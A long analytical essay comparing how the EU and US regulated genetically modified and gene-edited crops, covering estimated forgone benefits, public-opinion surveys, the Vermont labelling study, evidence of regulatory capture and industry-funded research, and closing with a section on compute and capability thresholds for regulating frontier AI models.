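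The results on who develops products are more convincing than those on speed. The American figures show a similar shift towards small companies when the data requirements fell, and much of that comparison is between transgenic plants under two different rules. A better test would follow the same trait through both of Argentina's routes, as Whelan and colleagues recommend. Herbicide tolerance would be a good choice because developers have used both routes for it.

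### Estimates of forgone benefits

The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026) estimates that keeping the old rules for gene-edited plants would have cost the EU between €171 billion and €335 billion a year, or more than €3 trillion over a decade. The ten-year total matches only the top of the annual range; the bottom would give about €1.7 trillion.

The Institute, which campaigns for lighter regulation, also says that herbicide-tolerant and insect-resistant crops grown elsewhere have raised yields by 22%, and that they added an average of $103 per hectare to farm incomes in 2020. These figures are reasonable grounds for thinking that European farmers have missed some benefit, but they come from farmers who chose to grow the crops, often because they had serious problems with weeds or insects. A farmer with fewer pests would gain less. The figures are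 also a poor guide to what the EU's 2026 law will achieve, because they describe transgenic traits, which the law leaves under the old rules.

Any estimate of what regulation cost by delaying a crop depends on how much of the delay the analyst attributes to regulation. Suppose a new crop would bring benefits worth €100 million a year and arrives ten years later than its developers hoped. If the rules caused the whole delay, they cost €1 billion. If technical problems would have delayed it for six of those years anyway, the rules cost €400 million. The estimate falls further if only half of the expected farmers would have planted it.

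Technical problems also slow the development of gene-edited crops. Companies in the Euroseeds survey said they still struggled to grow whole plants from edited cells in sunflowers, pulses and some cereals. *Improving abiotic stress tolerance of forage grasses* attributes the lack of investment in edited grasses to regulatory uncertainty, but adds that simple edits are unlikely to produce complex traits such as higher yield. Beghin and colleagues estimate that a new edited grapevine would take 23 years if regulated as a GMO, and 19 even if regulated as a conventional variety.

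Market obstacles can also keep a crop from being sold. In the Euroseeds survey, the companies with no interest in selling edited plants, even under lighter rules, all worked mainly or entirely in organic seed. Other companies may avoid a crop because they expect food manufacturers or export customers to refuse it. Strict rules may add to that reluctance, but repealing them would not necessarily end it.

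Counting only the higher yields overstates what Europe lost by keeping genetically modified crops out. A full estimate would subtract the harm that the rules prevented, such as the resistant weeds and dicamba damage that American farmers suffered.

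## What each approach did to public trust

A company earns nothing from an approved crop if people refuse to buy it. Supporters of strict regulation argue that people accept a new food more readily when they know a demanding regulator has examined it. Opponents argue that special tests and mandatory labels for one kind of food lead people to conclude that something is wrong with it. Europe had the stricter rules and the more hostile public, which seems to favour the opponents' claim, although much of the hostility came before the strictest rules.

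### European and American opinion in the 1990s

*Worlds apart?* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) compared a European survey from 1996 with an American one from 1997, when engineered crops were only starting to reach shops. The European survey covered about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries, according to The Irish Times' *Americans are `more positive' about GM foods than Europeans*. Europeans were more anxious than Americans about engineered food, trusted their regulators less, and were less likely to find arguments about health and safety reassuring.

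Europeans were more worried than Americans even though they did better on textbook questions about the science, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain their worry. They were not more afraid of biotechnology in general either, since Americans were less comfortable with genetic testing and animal-to-human transplants.

Opinion also varied widely within Europe. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) cites the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, in which opposition to genetically modified (GM) food in 1996 ranged from 20% in Spain to 69% in Austria, although both countries had the same EU directive. A later survey, *Japanese Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Food*, found the French significantly more resistant than the British to herbicide-tolerant crops, even though the two countries had shared EU rules for decades. Regulation may have shifted opinion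 everywhere, but it cannot account for differences this large between countries with the same law.

By November 1999 opposition had risen from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. It hardly changed in Austria, where it was already high, or in the Netherlands, where it went from 22% to 25%.

### Why Europeans became suspicious

The usual explanation for European distrust of genetically modified food is the cattle disease BSE. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in March 1996 they had to announce that the disease had probably spread to people. Gaskell told The Irish Times that food scares like this had alerted Europeans to the dangers of industrial farming and to weak oversight of it. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* summarises a similar argument, that the distrust grew out of events unrelated to genetic engineering. After such an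 episode, official reassurance can deepen distrust. Mohorčich quotes a North London woman speaking about GMOs in 1996: "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry."

BSE explains well why reassurance stopped working in Britain, but it does not explain well how opposition to GM food varied across Europe. In 1996, only 33% of people in Britain, the centre of the crisis, opposed GM food. Opposition was twice as high in Austria, which had not yet found a case of BSE.

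The way the first engineered crops arrived probably did some damage to public trust too. In the autumn of 1996, American exporters began shipping engineered soybeans to Europe unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones. Soya is an ingredient in many processed foods, so people could neither tell whether they were eating the new beans nor easily avoid them. Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, had been selling tomato paste labelled as made from genetically modified tomatoes. Nettleton (1999), a critic of the campaigns against GM food, recalls that it sold briskly. The paste was also cheaper than the ordinary kind, so the label may not explain the sales, but it evidently did not put many customers off.

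Sainsbury's and most of its competitors dropped GM food in 1999. According to Mohorčich, campaigners concentrated on supermarkets because a supermarket can pass pressure on to its suppliers. After the British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products, nearly every large European chain and food manufacturer did the same.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the United States, where restaurant and catering chains worried about campaigns against their French fries and farmers stopped growing an engineered potato that regulators had approved. Despite the lighter rules, buyers were still nervous about a crop that people would eat in a recognisable form.

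Others blame the press. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that engineered potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immunity. The Royal Society and other scientists strongly criticised the work. Price (2021, *Genetic Food Futures*) describes how four national newspapers then campaigned openly against GM food, and Birks (2000, *Eurotrends*) dates the peak of the headlines to ten days in February 1999. The coverage may well have hardened British opinion, but the gap between Europe and America already existed in 1996, and British newspapers are very unlikely to have caused the 30-point rise in Greece.

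Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the amount of coverage matters more than its tone. Between 1984 and 1996, European newspapers printed more articles about food biotechnology than *The Washington Post*, and generally more favourable ones, yet their readers became more hostile. But one newspaper is a small sample of the American press, and growing public concern could also have led editors to print more articles.

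Finally, the first engineered crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies. Jelsøe, Jesuino and colleagues report in *Biotechnology and the European public* that in the 1999 Eurobarometer, Europeans still supported medical and environmental uses of biotechnology while turning against GM food. The lack of a visible benefit is a convincing reason for that difference, but it does not explain why Americans objected less, since they got no more benefit from herbicide-tolerant soybeans than Europeans did.

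Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, challenge the common view that the public had merely misjudged the risks. If they are right, a stricter safety assessment would not address many opponents' objections.

Support for medical uses suggests that many Europeans judge genetic engineering partly by its purpose. This also complicates the idea that people object to the technique itself, which defenders of process-based regulation often rely on. But Europeans also care how a developer changed the plant. *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?* cites a comparison in which 37.5% of French consumers accepted moving a gene within the same kind of plant, and only 17.5% accepted combining many genes from different plants. The American figures were 77.3% and 52.7%.

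### Did public opinion produce the rules?

The order of events makes it hard to blame the rise in opposition on stricter regulation. The EU adopted its process trigger in 1990, and the approval law barely changed while opposition rose between 1996 and 1999. Supermarkets were already refusing GM products when five governments called for a halt in approvals in June 1999. The halt could have influenced the November 1999 survey, but it came too late to start the trend. The labelling rules of 2003 and the national cultivation bans of 2015 came long after voters had made their views clear.

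Public hostility did not automatically lead to strict rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* attributes the difference between the two regimes to recent changes in European politics that affected how governments there regulated risk in general. In an earlier paper, reported by Just Food, the political scientists Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel argue that BSE opened a "political window" for opponents of the new crops. Supporters were also weaker in Europe. In 1996–97, the EU had about 485 biotechnology companies with 39,000 employees, while the United States had some 1,300 with 153,000.

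Once the rules existed, they may have influenced public opinion themselves. A government that halts approvals gives people a reason to think there is something to worry about, and a supermarket that removes a product makes it look suspect. Surveys that only record opinion year by year cannot separate this effect from causes that predated the rules.

### Opinion since the rules tightened

If strict regulation reassures people, concern in Europe should have fallen after 2003. The published figures do fall, but the questions changed.

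| Eurobarometer | What people were responding to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Whether "food made from genetically modified organisms is dangerous" | 54% agreed |
| 2010 | How much GMOs in food worried them, rated separately from other risks | 66% worried |
| 2019 | Which topics on a list concerned them most | 27% chose GM ingredients |
| 2025 | Which topics they had heard of concerned them most, up to five | 25% chose GM ingredients |

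The 2005 figure comes from GMWatch's *GM food is dangerous say majority of Europeans* (2005). ISAAA's *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* takes the later results to show that concern more than halved between 2010 and 2019. GMWatch, which campaigns against engineered crops, thinks the industry is deluding itself. The comparison is certainly unreliable, because people could say they were worried about every item in 2010 but had to leave out anything that was not among their main concerns in 2019.

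Rankings are a somewhat better guide. GM food was the fourth most common worry in 2010, the eighth of 15 topics in 2019, and the ninth of 15 in 2025. This suggests a real but smaller decline in concern, though part of it may be due to the addition of new topics such as microplastics.

The latest wave, EFSA's *Special Eurobarometer 103.3 Food safety* (2025), surveyed more than 26,000 people in March and April 2025. Only 6% mentioned GMOs or biotechnology when asked to name their worries about food without seeing a list. When shown a list, 59% said they had heard of GM ingredients and 37% said they had heard of "new biotechnology in food production, e.g. genome editing". Roughly two in five of those who had heard of GM ingredients chose them as a main concern. Only 9% of all respondents chose genome editing, or about one in four of those who had heard of it.

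This is moderately good news for breeders who use gene editing, but few people had a settled view of the technology. Awareness of it had grown by eight percentage points since 2022, and only 4% of people had been concerned about it in 2019. Edited food was hardly on sale in Europe, so people were responding to a phrase in a questionnaire.

The same survey offers a weak test of whether trust in regulators reduces worry about GM food. Among people who trusted EU institutions on food risks, 24% chose GM ingredients as a main concern, compared with 29% of those who did not. Supporters of strict regulation would expect a difference in this direction, but it is small, and people who trust institutions may be less worried for other reasons. National differences were much larger. In Bulgaria, which has the same rules as the rest of the EU, 43% chose GM ingredients, more than chose any other topic.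 Greater awareness of the rules does not seem to have affected concern much either. EFSA's *More and more Europeans know how EU food safety works* reports that 79% of people knew that food safety regulations existed, six percentage points more than in 2022, while concern about GM ingredients stayed about the same.

Light regulation did not produce lasting confidence in the United States. Mohorčich cites support for GMOs there of up to 73% in 1995. In another series of polls, the share of Americans who said they would be more likely to buy food modified to resist insects rose from 51% in 1999 to 58% in 2001, despite the StarLink recalls in between. But *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* cites a Pew Research Center survey, published in 2015, in which only 37% of adults thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists in the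 American Association for the Advancement of Science. The polls asked different questions, so they do not measure a fall in confidence, but after two decades of eating these foods under a voluntary consultation system, most Americans did not say they were safe.

But Americans kept buying the food, perhaps because they cared less than the survey suggests, or because most of them could not tell which products contained it.

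### Vermont's labels

Vermont required food companies to label genetically engineered food from 1 July 2016, using plain wording such as "produced using genetic engineering". Many scientific organisations had opposed compulsory labels, and a common argument was that shoppers would read them as warnings.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, tested this by comparing Vermont with the rest of the country before and after the labels appeared, using 7,871 responses from five rounds of surveys. In Vermont, interviewers asked people by telephone whether they supported or opposed "the use of GMOs in the food supply". The national survey asked people online how concerned they were that genetically modified food posed a health hazard in what they would eat "in the next two weeks". Both used a five-point scale, with higher numbers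 meaning more opposition or concern.

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| *Labels required from July 2016* | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the national change from Vermont's. Average opposition in Vermont fell by 0.24 points after the labels, while concern elsewhere rose by 0.04, so the estimated effect is a fall of 0.28 points. The estimate stayed about the same when Kolodinsky and Lusk adjusted for age, income, politics and other characteristics. The different questions are less of a problem because the method compares each place with its own earlier answers.

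The headline result, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a model that also lets Vermont and the rest of the country follow separate trends. The model estimates a fall of 0.59 points, which is 19% of the level it predicts for Vermont after labelling, or 16% of the level it implies without labels. The simpler estimate is about 7%. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, so the larger figure depends on assuming that it would have kept rising.

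The table gives another reason for caution. Vermont's average in March 2017 was almost the same as in March 2014, and the national average was identical in both months. Most of the effect comes from an unusually high result just before the labels and an unusually low one just after. The labels may have calmed people who had become more worried by 2016, or arguments over the coming law may have raised opposition that faded once the arguments ended. Vermont had no ballot campaign, and people there were no more likely to have noticed information about genetic engineering after the labels than before, but two later surveys are too few to show which explanation is right.

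IFT's *Labeling may decrease opposition to genetically engineered food* reports that a federal law replaced Vermont's labelling law after 27 days, although labelled packets stayed on shelves for months. The surveys measured attitudes, not purchases, and Vermont may not be typical.

Kolodinsky and Lusk could not identify why attitudes improved, but they suggest that labels might give people a sense of control. Lusk also told Wallheimer that people who see the label on a brand they already trust may decide the ingredients must be all right. If so, the effect depends on familiar brands continuing to use the ingredients, which European brands mostly stopped doing.

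The evidence that labels act as warnings is also mixed. Kolodinsky and Lusk note that earlier studies relied on hypothetical labels and reached conflicting results. Mohorčich reports that consumers in places with compulsory labelling are "more critical of the technology". This could mean labels frighten people, but critical publics are also more likely to demand labels. The European experience suggests that campaigners can use labels to choose which products to target, a danger that a survey of shoppers would miss. A supermarket may then find it easier to change the recipe than to defend the label.

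The Vermont study is decent evidence that a plain label need not cause alarm. It provides little evidence about whether strict safety review reassures people, because the labels informed shoppers without changing how the food was reviewed for safety.

### Exemptions that developers declare for themselves

Under SECURE, American developers who decided that an edited plant was exempt did not have to tell the Department of Agriculture. Kuzma and other critics warned that this secrecy would damage trust. Even if every exempt plant is harmless, people who learn that they have been eating edited food that officials had not checked or publicly listed may feel deceived, much as Europeans did over the unlabelled soybeans. They may then doubt what the regulator says about other foods.

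Developers have an interest in deciding that their own products are exempt. Even an honest developer can be wrong, as the developer of the hornless cattle was.

Defenders of self-declaration can reply that breeders sell thousands of conventional varieties without asking permission, and hardly any shoppers mind. If a simple edit is indistinguishable from a natural mutation, requiring its developer to report it could suggest a danger that does not exist. These are good arguments about safety but less convincing ones about trust, because people may want to know who made a decision even when they would have agreed with it.

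A public register is a compromise between secrecy and a label on every packet. A developer would report what it had changed and why, without waiting for a safety assessment. The EU's 2026 law includes such a database for category 1 plants, and England keeps a register of precision-bred organisms. Few shoppers would look at one, but journalists, farmers and food companies could, and officials would know where to start investigating if something went wrong.

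Other proposals would give people outside government and industry a role in oversight. Kuzma and a colleague suggested in 2020 that companies, campaign groups, researchers and others form a coalition to publish basic information about edited crops. Price goes further, proposing a "Genetically Modified Organism Consortium" that would bring more people into the debate locally, nationally and globally. Price argues that one-way education fails because people judge science partly by whether they trust the institutions behind it, and because they know things about their own lives that experts do not.

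These ideas fit what the surveys show about distrust, but they are largely untested as ways of reducing it. The EU's database will not contain approved category 1 plants until the law applies in 2028. SECURE ended before edited food was common enough for most shoppers to have noticed the exemptions. The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, shows that laypeople can reach a careful decision about a new technology, but not whether the rest of the city trusted the laboratories more afterwards. A simple experiment would be to describe the same edited tomato to several randomly chosen groups, telling one that its developer had declared it exempt, another that officials had confirmed this, and a third that its details were on a public register, and then ask each group whether they would eat it.

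## Who shaped the rules: evidence of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to favour the interests of those it regulates. *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, 2015) credits the theory to the American legal scholar Richard Posner, who argued in 1974 that an industry may come to control its regulator. In a milder version of the theory, officials and politicians weigh the interests of many groups and listen most to those that can offer votes or money.

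A company can benefit from weak rules, which save it money on tests and get its products to market sooner, but also from strict rules if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Weltagrarbericht describes this effect of strict rules in the pesticide industry, where safety requirements have become steadily more demanding since the 1970s and no innovative small company has been able to challenge the multinationals. But governments tightened those rules because pesticides were harming wildlife and getting into drinking water, so the multinationals' advantage does not by itself show that they shaped the rules.

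Successful lobbying is not enough to show capture either, since a company may persuade officials because its evidence is good. The case for capture is stronger if officials overrule their own experts without a good reason, or if policy moves toward an industry's wishes when the evidence has not changed. Farm Foundation (2005) explains that an interest group's power depends on its resources, how similar its members' interests are, and how well it can control what they do. A few large seed companies have the advantage over millions of shoppers in all three respects. These factors help predict which group will get its way, but an investigator still has to find out how it did so.

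### Monsanto's two campaigns

Monsanto, then the leading agricultural biotechnology company, initially lobbied for more regulation. *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001), a New York Times article, reports that four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986 to ask for federal rules on engineered food. "We told him that we have to be regulated," one of the four recalled. The company had no biotechnology products to sell yet and feared that a nervous public would reject future ones unless the government appeared to be in charge.

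The White House had already published the Coordinated Framework that June, so the meeting cannot have produced it. But Monsanto had started lobbying before then. According to people at an earlier meeting, William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, doubted that his agency should regulate field tests at all. He gave way only after Monsanto's executives raised the prospect of hearings in Congress.

Monsanto seems to have supported costly rules because it wanted the government's approval as reassurance, not because it wanted to keep rivals out. Eichenwald and colleagues, drawing on confidential company records, describe a plan to win over politicians, environmental groups and consumers, and don't mention shutting out smaller firms. The public could have benefited too, if the rules had been good.

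Monsanto changed its strategy in the early 1990s under Robert Shapiro, the new head of its agricultural division, who wanted to move faster. In May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced the FDA's voluntary system for engineered foods, which left companies to decide what to test.

Some of the FDA's own scientists had objected. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist working on the policy, wrote that no data supported "the industry's pet idea" that there were no worrying unintended effects. The director of the agency's veterinary centre saw "ample scientific justification" for requiring tests and a review of each food. Three toxicologists wanted limited toxicity studies.

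This is the best evidence of capture in the American record. Monsanto wanted regulation in 1986 and much less of it by 1992, and federal policy moved the same way both times. But expert opinion had also changed. The National Academy of Sciences and its research council published their reassuring reports on engineered organisms in 1987 and 1989, and officials could have adopted the 1992 policy because they believed those reports. The Bush administration was also cutting regulation in many industries. Eichenwald and colleagues do not report how many FDA scientists disagreed with the objectors. Monsanto clearly had a great deal of influence, but it is harder to show that the policy would have been different without it.

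Henry Miller, a former FDA official who thinks engineered crops face far too much regulation, told Eichenwald and colleagues that the agencies had done "exactly what big agribusiness has asked them to do". Critics who want stricter rules say much the same. Monsanto lobbied both for stricter rules and for looser ones, so each side can cite a real episode.

The lighter policy may have hurt the companies that wanted it. Jeremy Rifkin, a leading campaigner against biotechnology, said that compulsory tests and labels would have made it harder to mobilise opposition. A retired head of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred thought Monsanto should have insisted on labels.

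Another common sign of capture is people moving between government and industry jobs. Mickey Kantor, President Clinton's trade negotiator and a friend of Shapiro's, later became a Monsanto director. His move is weak evidence that industry captured food safety regulation, because his job in government was to open foreign markets, which included pressing Europe to accept American crops.

### Oversight of American field trials

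The Department of Agriculture had conflicting roles. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1999) called it both the regulator of biotechnology and "its ardent booster". If this conflict made the department lenient, the leniency should be visible in how it supervised field trials.

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Controls Over Issuance of Genetically Engineered Organism Release Permits* (2005) reported on visits to 91 trial sites in 22 states. It found that APHIS sometimes knew only the state and county where a company planned to plant. Companies using the simpler notification route did not have to submit their containment plans for approval, and could describe them verbally if an inspector visited. APHIS also did not know that two large harvests of crops engineered to make medicines had been in storage for over a year.

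Another company's partner had planted soybeans on a field used the year before for a pharmaceutical crop. The rules prohibited this because leftover engineered plants could end up in the harvest. According to the auditors, quoted in Salon (2007), the officers responsible had not inspected the field during the monitoring period that year.

APHIS accepted most of the 28 recommendations but refused to collect containment plans from companies using notifications. The auditors replied that this amounted to "self-certification". When the USDA Office of Inspector General reviewed the matter again in 2015, three of the recommendations were still outstanding. In a sample of 599 permits and notifications, companies had failed to report planting in 14 cases and reported it late in 39. Six of the late reports came more than a year after planting, when the crops had been harvested and could no longer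 be inspected.

Poor administration explains these findings better than capture does, although lax supervision saves companies money and so is consistent with capture. The auditors blamed the stalled revision of Part 340, on which some commenters had wanted stricter rules and others looser ones, and a computer system that could not identify missing reports. From late 1999, APHIS also took longer to decide petitions, which companies would not want from an agency they controlled. The 2005 report found relatively few violations at the sites its auditors visited, although they could not check trials that APHIS did not know about.

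### Conflicts of interest at EFSA

In Europe, the main concern was the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012) examined EFSA and the EU's aviation, chemicals and medicines agencies. It concluded that none managed conflicts of interest adequately, although EFSA and the medicines agency had the most advanced policies.

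EFSA relied on about 1,200 outside experts, many from fields where industry hires the same people. The auditors found that most members of one scientific body had publicly advocated a concept before the body was asked to assess it. In another case, two experts were advising a private organisation on a concept while reviewing the same concept for EFSA. EFSA had decided that neither case was a conflict of interest. It was also inconsistent about links to a non-profit funded mainly by food and farming companies. Two members of EFSA's management board gave up their positions at the non-profit after press criticism, but six of EFSA's scientific experts kept their links to it.

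*Food safety watchdog among four slammed by EU court* (EUbusiness, 2012) reports EFSA's reply that it had already adopted many of the audit's recommendations. EFSA had also acted on some conflicts of interest before the audit. Two experts resigned after EFSA began proceedings against them for failing to declare interests, and EFSA then reviewed the scientific work they had contributed to.

In the best-known case, the head of EFSA's GMO unit left in 2008 for a job in biotechnology regulatory affairs at Syngenta, which sells engineered crops. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, records that she started less than two months after leaving and that EFSA imposed no waiting period or conditions. FoodNavigator's *Case closed?* reports the final ruling that EFSA had mishandled the move.

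None of this shows that a conflict of interest changed EFSA's opinion of a crop. The auditors examined procedures and did not try to judge individual conflicts. A better test would compare EFSA's opinions on Syngenta's crops with its opinions on similar crops from other companies, before and after the move. If biotechnology companies did capture EFSA, it did little to get their crops grown in Europe, because governments kept blocking crops that EFSA had found safe.

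### Who gained from European restrictions?

Zilberman and colleagues think other interests help explain why Europe was so restrictive. Insect-resistant crops replace some insecticide, and around 2000 sales of farm chemicals fell by about 10% as farmers spent more on engineered seed. Many of the chemical companies that lost sales were European, while most of the companies selling the seed were American. European governments therefore had less reason than the US government to welcome the technology.

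Some farmers also had reason to object to engineered crops, which lower growers' costs but also increase supply. Zilberman and colleagues estimate that the added supply lowered soybean prices by 20–40%. A farmer who does not grow the new crop gets the lower price without the savings. Consumers gain from cheaper food, but each gains too little to campaign for it. Environmental groups were better organised and had more political power in Europe than in America.

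This account identifies who might have wanted strict rules, but is much weaker at showing that they brought those rules about. The EU adopted its process trigger in 1990, before anyone was selling engineered crops, so lost pesticide sales cannot explain it. Lost sales could have contributed to the halt in approvals from 1998, but showing this would require evidence that chemical companies lobbied for the halt. The companies' interests were also divided, since several European chemical firms were developing engineered crops themselves. Bayer, for example, later applied to sell them in the EU.

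The rules were also poorly suited to protecting farmers. The EU lets companies import engineered soybeans and oilseed rape that European farmers cannot grow, so they still compete with cheaper imports. Livestock farmers benefit from cheap imported feed, which may be one reason import approvals continued.

Campaign groups can gain influence from strict rules and claim them as a victory, but weak rules can also help them raise money. Eichenwald and colleagues report that American groups told foundations the government was letting biotechnology companies regulate themselves, and then raised several million dollars from those foundations.

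Even if all these groups influenced European policy, "capture" would be misleading for much of it, because campaigners and wheat farmers were not the companies that the GMO rules regulated. They were competing for politicians' support, as interest groups do in any democracy, and a large part of the public agreed with them. A government that simply followed its voters in 1999 would have adopted much the same policy.

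### Who produces the safety evidence

Regulators on both continents depend heavily on data from developers. The European Court of Auditors notes that most scientific opinions from the agencies it examined used research that industry carried out or paid for. Under this arrangement companies, rather than the public, pay to test their products, but they also control which studies are done.

*Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes* (Diels, Cunha and colleagues, 2011) tested whether researchers' ties to industry were linked to their conclusions. The team searched two databases and found 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of genetically engineered food and feed. Two team members classified each article's conclusions without seeing who had written or funded it, and a third classified the authors' employers and funding. The table leaves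 out two articles with neutral conclusions, and its last two rows cover only articles that declared their funding.

| Tie to industry | Favourable to the crop | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author worked for industry | 41 | 0 |
| No author worked for industry | 39 | 12 |
| Funding from a company with an interest in the result | 5 | 1 |
| No such funding | 29 | 8 |

All 41 articles with an industry author were favourable, and a difference this large from the other articles would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Funding made no detectable difference (p = 0.631), but only six articles declared funding from an interested company, so the test had little chance of detecting one. Five of those six were favourable, close to the 4.7 (about 78%) expected if funding had no effect.

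Diels and colleagues also combined the two kinds of conflict and found a significant link with favourable results (p = 0.005). But 41 of the 44 articles with a conflict had an industry author, so this result comes almost entirely from the authors' employers and is poor evidence that company grants influence university scientists. More than half of all the articles declared no funding, including most of those with an industry author.

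The link with employment is strong, but it has several possible causes. Company scientists may design less demanding tests or leave bad results unpublished. They may also study safer products, because companies drop crops that do badly in early tests and publish studies of the rest. Independent scientists could help identify the cause by repeating the companies' studies on the same crops. But Diels and colleagues point out that seed companies' technology agreements could stop outsiders from studying a crop without permission, even after it was on sale.

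Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, examined a much larger sample of 672 articles on whether insect-resistant crops control pests and whether that control lasts. They could determine whether there was a conflict of interest in 579 of the articles, and 40% of those had one. About 54% of the articles with a conflict favoured the companies, compared with 36% of those without one.

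Part of the gap in favourable results came from the choice of topic. Researchers with ties to industry more often studied whether the crops worked, which usually produced favourable results, and less often whether pests were becoming resistant. But a gap remained within each topic. Among articles on resistance and durability, 38% of those with a conflict of interest were favourable, against 28% of those without. The results could also explain some of the industry ties, because academics with favourable findings may invite a company scientist to be a co-author, and a company may prefer not to appear on a paper with unfavourable ones.

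These articles measured how well the crops performed, so they cannot confirm the result on food safety. Research on ordinary food is not much help either. The University of Sydney's *full extent of bias into food industry research remains unknown* (2016) describes a review that found 12 relevant reports among 775 on nutrition research and could not estimate how much industry sponsorship affected results.

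Guillemaud and colleagues propose that companies, governments and campaign groups pay into a common fund that an independent agency would use to commission studies. Companies would still bear much of the cost but would no longer choose the researchers. Regulators could start with the questions that companies have least reason to study, such as how quickly pests become resistant.

### Which trigger is easier to capture?

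A process trigger gives officials little discretion over which plants to review. If a plant contains inserted DNA, a company can't avoid review by persuading an official that the trait is harmless. Companies have to lobby over the definition instead, which they can do only in public and when lawmakers are revising it. They can also change their technique to avoid the definition, as Scotts did with its bluegrass.

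A broad process trigger puts even simple products through an expensive review, which favours companies that can afford it. Large companies filed three-quarters of APHIS's petitions before 2020. There is little sign that big firms supported costly rules to exclude small ones, although this is the effect one would expect if they had. In Europe, both large and small breeders wanted lighter rules for gene editing after the 2018 judgment, even though keeping the strict rules would have hurt small firms most.

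A product trigger can spare small firms that expense, but somebody has to decide whether a trait is new or risky enough to need review, and in Canada that is normally the developer. An official who checks the decision will probably rely on the developer's data, and a lenient judgement about one obscure trait is unlikely to attract attention. Rules therefore seem somewhat easier to weaken quietly in product-based systems, while process-based systems are more likely to protect large companies from competition.

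The trigger matters less once a plant is under review, because both systems then rely on company data. EFSA relies on it under a process trigger, and APHIS had the same kind of trigger when it let companies vouch for their own containment plans. The FDA's 1992 policy, which treated engineered food like any other, left even more to the companies.

The Breakthrough Institute wants the United States to adopt a published list of "red flags" that would trigger a review of a plant regardless of how its breeder made it. This would limit officials' discretion while still basing the decision to review on the product. Companies would lobby over the list, so it would help if the regulator had to publish its reasons for adding or removing an item, along with the studies it relied on and who paid for them.

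## What brings a frontier AI model under regulation today

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires a developer to get a licence before releasing an AI model. Both have rules that apply to only some models, so lawmakers have had to choose what triggers them, as they did for engineered crops. Some rules depend on how much computation was used to train the model, some on what the model can do in tests, and some on the company's size.

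### Compute thresholds

A developer trains a language model on text split into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts each token, and software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to improve the next prediction. A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A simple formula gives a good estimate:

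training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, making the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and calculating the correction takes about four more.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and Llama 3.1 used nearly four times that many. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, about 2.6 times as many as Meta used.

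This is close to a process trigger, because it depends on how the developer made the model, and it has the same advantages. Developers can roughly tell before training begins whether the rule will cover their model, since they have to reserve the chips, and lawmakers don't need to list dangerous abilities in advance. But a regulator with a copy of the model can only count its parameters, not the tokens used to train it, so the regulator has to rely on the company's records, as it does with gene-edited seed.

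Training computation is probably a better guide to risk than gene insertion. Among models built with similar methods at about the same time, those trained with more computation are generally more capable, whereas inserting a gene can make a plant more hazardous, less hazardous, or no different.

The relationship between training computation and ability weakens as methods improve. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model five months after Llama 3.1. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 still beat Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks, yet only Llama 3.1 is above the EU's threshold. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every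 year, then in a little over three years a model as capable as one now at California's threshold could be trained with less computation than the EU's threshold.

A second gap is the computation used to run a model after it has been trained. The European and Californian totals include later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning, but not this computation. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, so running it for longer could make a dangerous task possible without bringing the model any closer to the threshold. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, a million tokens of work takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly one 47-millionth of what its training took.

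A fixed threshold can also cover too much, because as chips get cheaper, models far behind the frontier will cross it. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold applies a rule to a model because of what tests show it can do. It is AI's closest equivalent to a product-based trigger, and more efficient training methods do not weaken it. The clearest example is the US federal review, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good a model must be at cyberattacks and related tasks to count as a "covered frontier model".

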